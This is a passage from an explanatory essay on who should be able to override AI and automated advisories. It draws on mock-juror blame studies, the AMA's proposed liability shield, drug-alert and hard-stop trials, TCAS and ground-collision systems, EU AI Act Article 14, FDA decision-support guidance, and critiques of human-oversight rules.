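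The second version changed both the number of readings and whether the radiologist formed an opinion before seeing the AI's. The researchers acknowledge that the earlier opinion, rather than the second reading, may explain the result. This matters to hospitals because writing a brief note before the AI's result appears would take less time than two full readings. Bettelheim asks whether radiologists have time for a second reading. AJMC (2026), a health-care news outlet, adds that nobody knows whether double reading would protect a radiologist when the AI has also missed the disease.

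The radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion and the patient suffered the same harm in both versions, so participants were responding to how careful the radiologist seemed. A procedure can therefore reduce blame without improving diagnosis, and the order of steps that best protects the doctor from blame may not be the best one for the patient. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did somewhat better on the final diagnosis.

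### When following the AI causes harm

In every case in Bernstein's two experiments, the radiologist missed a disease, so the experiments provide no evidence about blame for following a false flag. That mistake can also be serious. If the AI flags a bleed that a stroke patient doesn't have, doctors who believe it may withhold the t-PA that could have prevented a disability.

The blame for this second mistake determines how far the blame for the first distorts the decision. In the opening example, the radiologist lost 40 C for missing a disease and nothing for ordering a needless scan. If she also lost 2 C for a needless scan, her threshold would be 3/63, or 1/21, the same as the patient's. Blame does not distort her decision if it is proportional to the harm each error does. Bernstein's experiments measure the blame for only one of the two errors.

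Other researchers have studied harm after a doctor follows AI advice, though in a different kind of case. Legal scholars had expected the law to punish doctors who followed AI advice that departed from standard care, which would discourage them from using it. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this with 2,000 US adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with members of the public in the US and Germany and with German doctors in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. They included the doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while in the US a lay jury usually decides.

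Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted the hospital's AI about her chemotherapy. The AI recommended a standard or nonstandard dose, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

| The doctor's decision | US public | German public | German doctors |
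|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Gave the standard dose against the AI's advice | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Gave a nonstandard dose, as the AI advised | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Gave a nonstandard dose against the AI's advice | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Among the US public, following the AI's advice raised the rating of the doctor's decision by 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor gave, and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.29. A doctor who rejects an AI's advice to give the standard dose gets neither increase, and this decision had the lowest rating in all three groups. When the AI recommends a nonstandard dose, the doctor gets only one of the increases, whether they accept or reject the advice. Tacconelli and colleagues found that participants judged these two choices about equally reasonable.

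This is some evidence that following AI advice protects a doctor even when it leads to harm, and that medical experts share the public's view. If it also holds for false flags, the incentive to follow the AI is stronger than Bernstein's experiments alone show. But choosing a dose for a patient with a known cancer is different from treating someone for a disease she does not have. The differences in ratings are also modest, and nobody knows how many verdicts a change of 0.4 on a seven-point scale would alter.

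### The proposal to shield doctors

Christopher Myers of Johns Hopkins University and two co-authors argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that doctors get more blame than they should, because people see them as in control of the technology and so "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator". People consistently saw doctors as more liable than the AI's vendor, the hospital that adopted it or the regulator. In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), Myers calls the burden that AI can place on doctors "almost superhuman".

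The argument depends on how much control the doctor has. A radiologist who can look at the flagged area again has a good deal of control, but a doctor has much less when an AI recommends a plausible treatment based on an outdated diagnosis or missing laboratory results that she cannot see. The American Medical Association (AMA) uses the second situation to argue for changing the law.

*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA published a framework in October dividing liability between doctors, developers and health systems. The framework also criticised indemnification clauses, which can make a vendor's customer pay for the vendor's legal losses. In November the AMA called for federal and state laws to shield doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. *Doctors want liability shield from AI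 mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) lists the AMA's other demands. AI companies would have to carry enough liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. A hospital, insurer or vendor that required doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for any resulting harmful errors.

The association wants to change outcomes like that of an Alabama lawsuit, in which a family sued over a death that involved a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The software's developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. A vendor that can avoid liability this way has less financial reason to reduce its product's errors, and a doctor who must use the product cannot negotiate the licence.

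The shield would do less for the radiologist in Bernstein's experiments. The AI was right and the patient was harmed because the radiologist overrode it, so it is hard to argue that the AI product caused the injury. A law that protected doctors who followed wrong advice, but not those who wrongly overrode good advice, would make following the AI even safer legally for doctors. It would relieve them of blame for errors they could not have caught, but might also give them less reason to look for errors they could catch. The effect would depend largely on whether "used as intended" included checking the advice.

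The AMA represents the people the shield would protect. Hospitals also have an interest, and they generally want developers and vendors to take responsibility for monitoring the systems. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposes monitoring rules that add work regardless of a product's risk.

### From mock jurors to courts

Participants in these experiments read a short description and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and lawyers for both sides and then have to agree with one another. A radiologist's lawyer could call an expert to explain why the bleed was hard to see, which might shrink the penalty, and the patient's lawyer could show the jury the AI's mark on the scan, which might enlarge it. The differences between randomly assigned groups are therefore more informative than the percentages, and a finding of 73% in an online experiment does not mean a radiologist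 would lose 73% of such trials.

Inattention is another problem with online participants. Tacconelli and colleagues excluded people who did not finish or failed attention checks, which left 2,808 of 4,961. Participants in all the experiments also learn that the patient came to harm. Hindsight may have made every radiologist look more careless, but it does not bias the comparison between groups, since the harm is the same in each.

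Researchers cannot yet use court records to correct these estimates, because there are few precedents on AI and malpractice. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that most malpractice cases settle out of court and out of the public record, and that the rest take years. Mock verdicts may still help explain settlements, because lawyers negotiating them have to guess what a jury would do.

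The experiments also start after the harm has happened, so they measure how jurors judge a doctor but not how often she harms patients. Her risk of losing a lawsuit depends on both. If the AI is more accurate than she is, following it lowers that risk by reducing harm, even if jurors are indifferent to the AI. None of the experiments measured whether doctors change their decisions because they expect blame. Researchers could test this by giving radiologists the same flagged scans under different liability rules and counting the follow-up tests they order.

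## Rules and designs that settle who may override

Hospitals, plant owners, airlines and regulators decide how easily a person can override an advisory well before a patient is harmed and jurors judge the override. The table lists six arrangements, ordered from the most freedom to override to the least.

| Arrangement | Example |
|---|---|
| Free override | A doctor dismisses a drug alert with a click |
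| Override with a stated reason | A doctor keeps the order but has to say why |
| Override needing a second person | A doctor must phone the pharmacy first |
| Duty to follow, with narrow exceptions | A pilot must obey a resolution advisory unless it would endanger the aircraft |
| Automatic action that the person can cancel | The autopilot of some Airbus airliners flies the advisory unless the pilot disconnects it |
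| Automatic action that nobody can cancel in time | A US Air Force fighter pulls up just before it would hit the ground |

### Clicks and reasons

Most drug alerts let the doctor override freely or ask her for a reason. Whether that freedom helps patients depends on how often overrides are right. Suppose a right override prevents harm A, such as a patient going without a drug, and a wrong one causes harm B, such as a dangerous interaction. If a share s of the overrides are right, allowing them does more good than harm when s × A is greater than (1 − s) × B, which rearranges to:

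s > B / (A + B)

In Nanji's study of outpatient prescriptions, reviewers approved 92% of allergy overrides and 12% of kidney overrides. At those rates, letting prescribers override allergy alerts freely is worthwhile even if a wrong override does ten times as much harm as a right one prevents. Overriding kidney alerts does more harm than good unless a right override prevents more than seven times the harm that a wrong one causes. The exact figures are uncertain, but a hospital could reasonably leave allergy alerts as they are and make kidney alerts harder to dismiss.

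The mildest control on overrides is to ask for a reason. In experiments by Skitka's group, students made fewer errors when they expected to justify their performance, though people may come to pick a reason from a list without thinking. The reasons can also help a hospital fix its alerts. If a doctor writes that the patient doesn't have the listed allergy, a pharmacist can correct the record so that the false alert doesn't return.

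### The hard-stop trial

Brian Strom and colleagues tested a much stronger obstacle in a trial published in 2010. It was meant to stop clinicians from prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that increases the risk of bleeding in patients who take warfarin. Between August 2006 and February 2007, they randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to a "nearly hard stop" alert or to standard practice. Doctors who received the alert could not prescribe the combination without calling the pharmacy, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*.

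The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded this way to 111 of 194 alerts (57%) with the hard stop and 20 of 148 (14%) without it. But after six months the university's review board ended the trial because four patients in the hard-stop group had experienced delays in getting a drug they needed, which was warfarin for two of them and the antibiotic for the other two. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, said none of the four was harmed.

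At the rate seen under standard practice, 194 alerts would have led to about 26 desired responses, so the hard stop produced about 85 more. There was one known delay for every 21 of these extra responses. The stop would be worth having if the average delay does less than 21 times as much harm as the average prescription prevented. The trial's measure cannot show whether this is true, because it counts a clinician who gives up a drug the patient needs as a success and misses anyone who reorders the drug after eleven minutes.

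The delays may also have been avoidable. The interaction usually takes days to develop, so a hospital could let the doctor give the first dose immediately and have a pharmacist review the order the same day. That would keep the second opinion and remove most of the risk of waiting for it.

A second opinion helps most when it is independent. In the earlier example, the AI is right 90% of the time and the doctor 80%, with independent errors. Suppose the doctor may override the AI only if a second doctor, equally accurate and unaware of either answer, agrees with her. Out of 1,000 cases, the second doctor would support the right answer in 144 of the 180 where only the AI is right and 64 of the 80 where only the first doctor is. Adding the 720 cases where the AI and the first doctor are both right gives 928 correct decisions, compared with 900 for the AI alone. The rule would require second opinions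 in the 260 cases where only one of them is right, and the gain would shrink if the two doctors tended to make the same mistakes.

### Bypassing a safety trip

Process plants also use a second-person rule for safety trips, which shut equipment down automatically when a reading passes a dangerous limit. Operators sometimes need to bypass a trip, for example to test its sensor while the plant is running. Plants commonly require a written permit, a manager's approval and a time limit for a bypass. IEC 61511, the international standard for these safety systems, allows a plant to keep running with a bypass only if other measures reduce the risk enough. One such measure is a person who watches a separate gauge and can shut the unit down by hand.

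A bypass needs stricter control than a dismissed drug alert because it removes protection against every hazard that arises until someone ends the bypass. If a dangerous rise in pressure happens about once a year, an eight-hour bypass has about a 0.1% chance of coinciding with one, while a bypass forgotten for 30 days has about an 8% chance. The time limit may therefore matter as much as the second signature.

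### Why pilots have a duty to follow

*Assessment of pilot response to TCAS RA guidance material*, by the airlines' association IATA and EUROCONTROL, summarises the international rules on resolution advisories. The crew must disengage the autopilot and obey the advisory at once, even against a controller's instruction, then return to their assigned altitude once the conflict is over. If they receive a climb advisory while the aircraft is set up for landing, they should abandon the landing.

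The rule is strict because TCAS coordinates the two aircraft. Suppose they are at the same altitude, and TCAS instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend, each at 1,500 feet per minute. After 20 seconds, the aircraft are 1,000 feet apart if both crews comply, but only 500 feet apart if one stays level. If one crew instead climbs or descends with the other aircraft at the same rate, the two remain at the same altitude, even though the other crew followed its instruction. Over Überlingen, the Boeing crew responded correctly by descending, but the Tupolev descended too, so the Boeing's descent did not prevent the collision.

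Londner and Moss also describe the US exception for crews who have definitely seen the other aircraft. This exception makes most sense when the other aircraft has no TCAS, because then no second crew is following a matching instruction. But a pilot usually can't tell whether another aircraft has TCAS by looking out of the window.

A clear duty to follow an advisory also protects the pilot who does so. Flight Safety Foundation quotes FAA guidance that lists concern about air traffic clearances and fear of later FAA scrutiny among the reasons crews hesitate to follow advisories. A doctor has no comparable rule, and the possibility of a lawsuit can affect her decision whatever the evidence supports.

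### Letting the autopilot follow the advisory

Many crews still respond too weakly or too late. Airbus therefore equipped its A380 and A350 airliners to fly the manoeuvre without pilot action, according to *Risks from In-Flight Pilot Error Persist*, 50SkyShades' reprint of a 2015 Wall Street Journal story. The pilot can disconnect the function and fly by hand.

*Can we automate compliance to Collision Avoidance resolution advisories?* (Pritchett, 2014) cites an earlier simulator study in which pilots let the automation fly the manoeuvre in 83% of runs. When they disconnected it, the advisory had generally confused them and a controller had told them to do something else. *Attempting to automate compliance to aircraft collision avoidance advisories* (2016) reports a simulator study in which automatic execution improved compliance overall, but pilots disengaged it in some of the same situations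 where pilots had not complied when flying by hand.

Automation removes the failures caused by slow or clumsy flying, so those that remain suggest that some pilots disagreed with the advisory or did not understand it. A pilot who can cancel the manoeuvre can still act on that disagreement. Improving pilots' understanding might help more. In *Training pilots for collision avoidance within a realistic operating context*, after pilots practised with advisories that conflicted with other information, they complied with such advisories more often. Pritchett and Hansman (1997), in *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands*, found that pilots in a simulator agreed more with an alerting system when their display was consistent with it.

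Automatic execution also created a new task for pilots. Once the conflict was over, they had trouble remembering which autopilot settings they had been using and which speed or altitude the controller had assigned. According to the 2016 paper, the autopilot's settings after the manoeuvre may also be unsuitable for returning to the clearance.

### Acting when the pilot cannot

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System has flown on F-16 fighters since 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot. In 2016 it saved a student pilot in Arizona who had lost consciousness during a turn.

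A conscious pilot can cancel the recovery with a switch, but the system acts so late that he would hardly have time to attempt another recovery. Fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, and a system that pulled up early would interfere with them and might tempt them to switch it off. The designers therefore made it wait until a competent pilot would already have pulled up, which leaves the pilot nearly all the time in which his own judgement could be useful.

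Automatic action is much more dangerous when the machine can be wrong and the crew do not understand it. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) discusses the two Boeing 737 Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. An automated flight-control system called MCAS had a design flaw, and Boeing had misled the FAA about it, so pilots' training materials lacked adequate information about the system. The crews had switches that could stop MCAS from moving the tail, but an override is of little use to someone who doesn't know what the automation is doing.

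### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets rules on human oversight for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The current text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider, the company that supplies a system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable those people to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output in any particular situation, stop the system safely, and remain aware of automation bias.

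The Article makes override possible but does not set conditions for it. For example, it does not specify whether a hospital may ask for a reason or a second signature before a doctor overrides an AI advisory.

Article 14 does require a second person for one use, but as a check on following the AI. At least two competent people must separately confirm a remote biometric identification, such as a face match in a crowd, before an organisation acts on it. This makes sense when a false match could lead to the arrest of an innocent person. However, EU or national law can waive the requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum work, where a false match can do great harm.

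None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them because technical standards and national supervision were late. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates.

| High-risk systems | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as employment, law enforcement and access to essential services (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
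| Products under EU product-safety law, such as many medical devices, and their safety components (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

Some systems will be exempt for longer. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that systems put on the market for the listed uses before December 2027 have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them later. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if no one modifies them. The amendments also moved machinery into a part of the Act with fewer duties and narrowed the definition of a safety component. An AI system that only improves a plant's efficiency no longer counts as one unless its failure would endanger people.

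Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Article requires only awareness of automation bias. The Article places that duty on the provider, although the bias arises in the workplace of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A separate article requires deployers to choose competent overseers. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because proving that an overseer relied too much on the AI requires knowing the right decision. They suggest that technical standards should refer to current research on how people use AI.

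In experiments, doctors with 20 hours of AI training still lost accuracy when the advice was wrong, which supports Laux and Ruschemeier's doubt about awareness. Laux and Ruschemeier do not stress the opposite error, rejecting good advice. Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, yet the doctors who used CORA lost three times as many right answers by rejecting good advice as by accepting bad advice. An overseer who heeds the Act's warning could reject even more good advice.

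### What the FDA leaves unregulated

American law approaches the question from the other side. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, explains which advisory software for health professionals falls outside the legal definition of a medical device. Software that falls outside it does not need the agency's clearance. The guidance is not binding, but the four conditions it interprets come from a 2016 law:

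- The software does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a professional's decision and does not direct it.
- It lets the professional review the basis of its recommendation independently, so that she does not rely mainly on the software.

Ordinary drug-interaction alerts can meet all four criteria, but an AI system that marks tumours on scans fails the first. FDA (2026) considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review anything. It adds that automation bias increases in urgent situations. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from suitable records can therefore fall outside FDA oversight, while one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours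 cannot. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), another law firm's summary, notes that the agency has still not defined "time critical".

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by describing in plain language what input the software needs, how they built it, which patients its data came from and how well it performed in tests. The software should also point out missing or unexpected data about the patient.

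Under the exemption, the doctor's ability to check the advice in effect replaces the regulator's check. The time limit is sensible, since nobody can review a recommendation without time to read it. The rest of the exemption is less sound, because being able to review the basis of advice does not ensure that a doctor will find the flaw in it. Doctors could read CORA's sources, but they often gave up a right answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one.

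### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher who studies how governments use algorithms, made a broader version of this criticism before the AI Act became law. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies and argues that they rely on people to override algorithms, which people do badly, so requiring oversight gives a false sense of security. The requirement can also help a government adopt a faulty algorithm, because officials can point to the person who is supposed to catch its errors. Green would instead make agencies justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the planned oversight works, before using it.

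Much of the evidence supports Green's view. Nine in ten of the bail judges who overrode an algorithm did worse than the algorithm, and radiologists reading knee scans would have been more accurate if they had always accepted the AI's answer.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price agree that people placed in these positions often fail, but they reply that accuracy is only one reason to have a person there. The nine roles they list include correcting errors, such as a sound general answer that does not fit a particular case, and taking over when the system breaks down. The person may also give reasons for the decision, protect the dignity of those it affects, slow the process down, or be accountable for the result. A rule that fails to improve accuracy might still serve one of these purposes.

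The argument from unforeseen cases is the stronger part of the reply. No test can measure how an algorithm performs in a situation its designers never imagined, and somebody has to be able to stop it when one arises. The argument from accountability is weaker, because a person can be blamed without having had real control. Crootof and colleagues give the example of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. A confusing touchscreen had let the crew transfer steering between stations without realising it. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, while nobody responsible for developing or deploying the technology faced any known consequences.

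The two positions are compatible in practice. A hospital could keep a person in charge to handle unforeseen cases and still have to show, as Green proposes, that she can do what the rule expects. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four conditions to check: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The Tupolev's captain had full control of his aircraft but lacked the knowledge he needed, so giving him more authority would not have helped.

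### Conditions that favour each arrangement

The first consideration is time, because a person can use her judgement only if she can check the advice and still act before the harm occurs. A doctor deciding about warfarin has hours or days, so she has time to phone someone. A pilot has five seconds to begin responding, which is too little time for any arrangement that depends on investigation.

The rule should also depend on which mistake can be undone. A crew that climbs needlessly can soon return to its altitude, so it makes sense to follow the advisory first and question it later. A missile launch is final, so somebody should confirm it first. The Patriot crews of 2003 had neither the time nor the means to confirm an irreversible decision, and no rule about authority would have given them either.

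Doctors' private information is a reason to give them more freedom to override an AI advisory. A patient may have told the doctor something that is not in the record, and a duty to follow the advisory would force the doctor to ignore it. If the doctor states a reason for overriding, others can use that information, and the hospital can check later whether it was as important as the doctor thought.

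How much freedom to grant then depends on measured reliability. The formula for s applies to each kind of alert, and with enough cases it could apply to each person. A hospital that does not yet know how often overrides are right can begin by asking doctors for their reasons and reviewing a sample of overrides. It should repeat the review after a major change to the AI, because a more accurate system leaves fewer errors for doctors to correct.

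Coordination can outweigh all of this. Even a pilot with excellent judgement cannot know what the other crew will do if she departs from the shared plan. The same would apply to any system that gives coordinated instructions to several people.

| Arrangement | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|
| Free override | There is time to check, people often know something the system does not, and most overrides prove right |
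| Stated reason | As above, but nobody yet knows how often overrides are right |
| Second person | A wrong override does serious harm, and an independent reviewer can answer before the delay does |
| Duty to follow | There are only seconds to act, following is easy to undo, and one person's override can defeat another's response |
| Automatic, with a way to cancel | People accept the advice but carry it out too slowly or too weakly |
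| Automatic, too late to cancel | The person may be incapacitated, doing nothing is usually fatal, and false activations are very rare |
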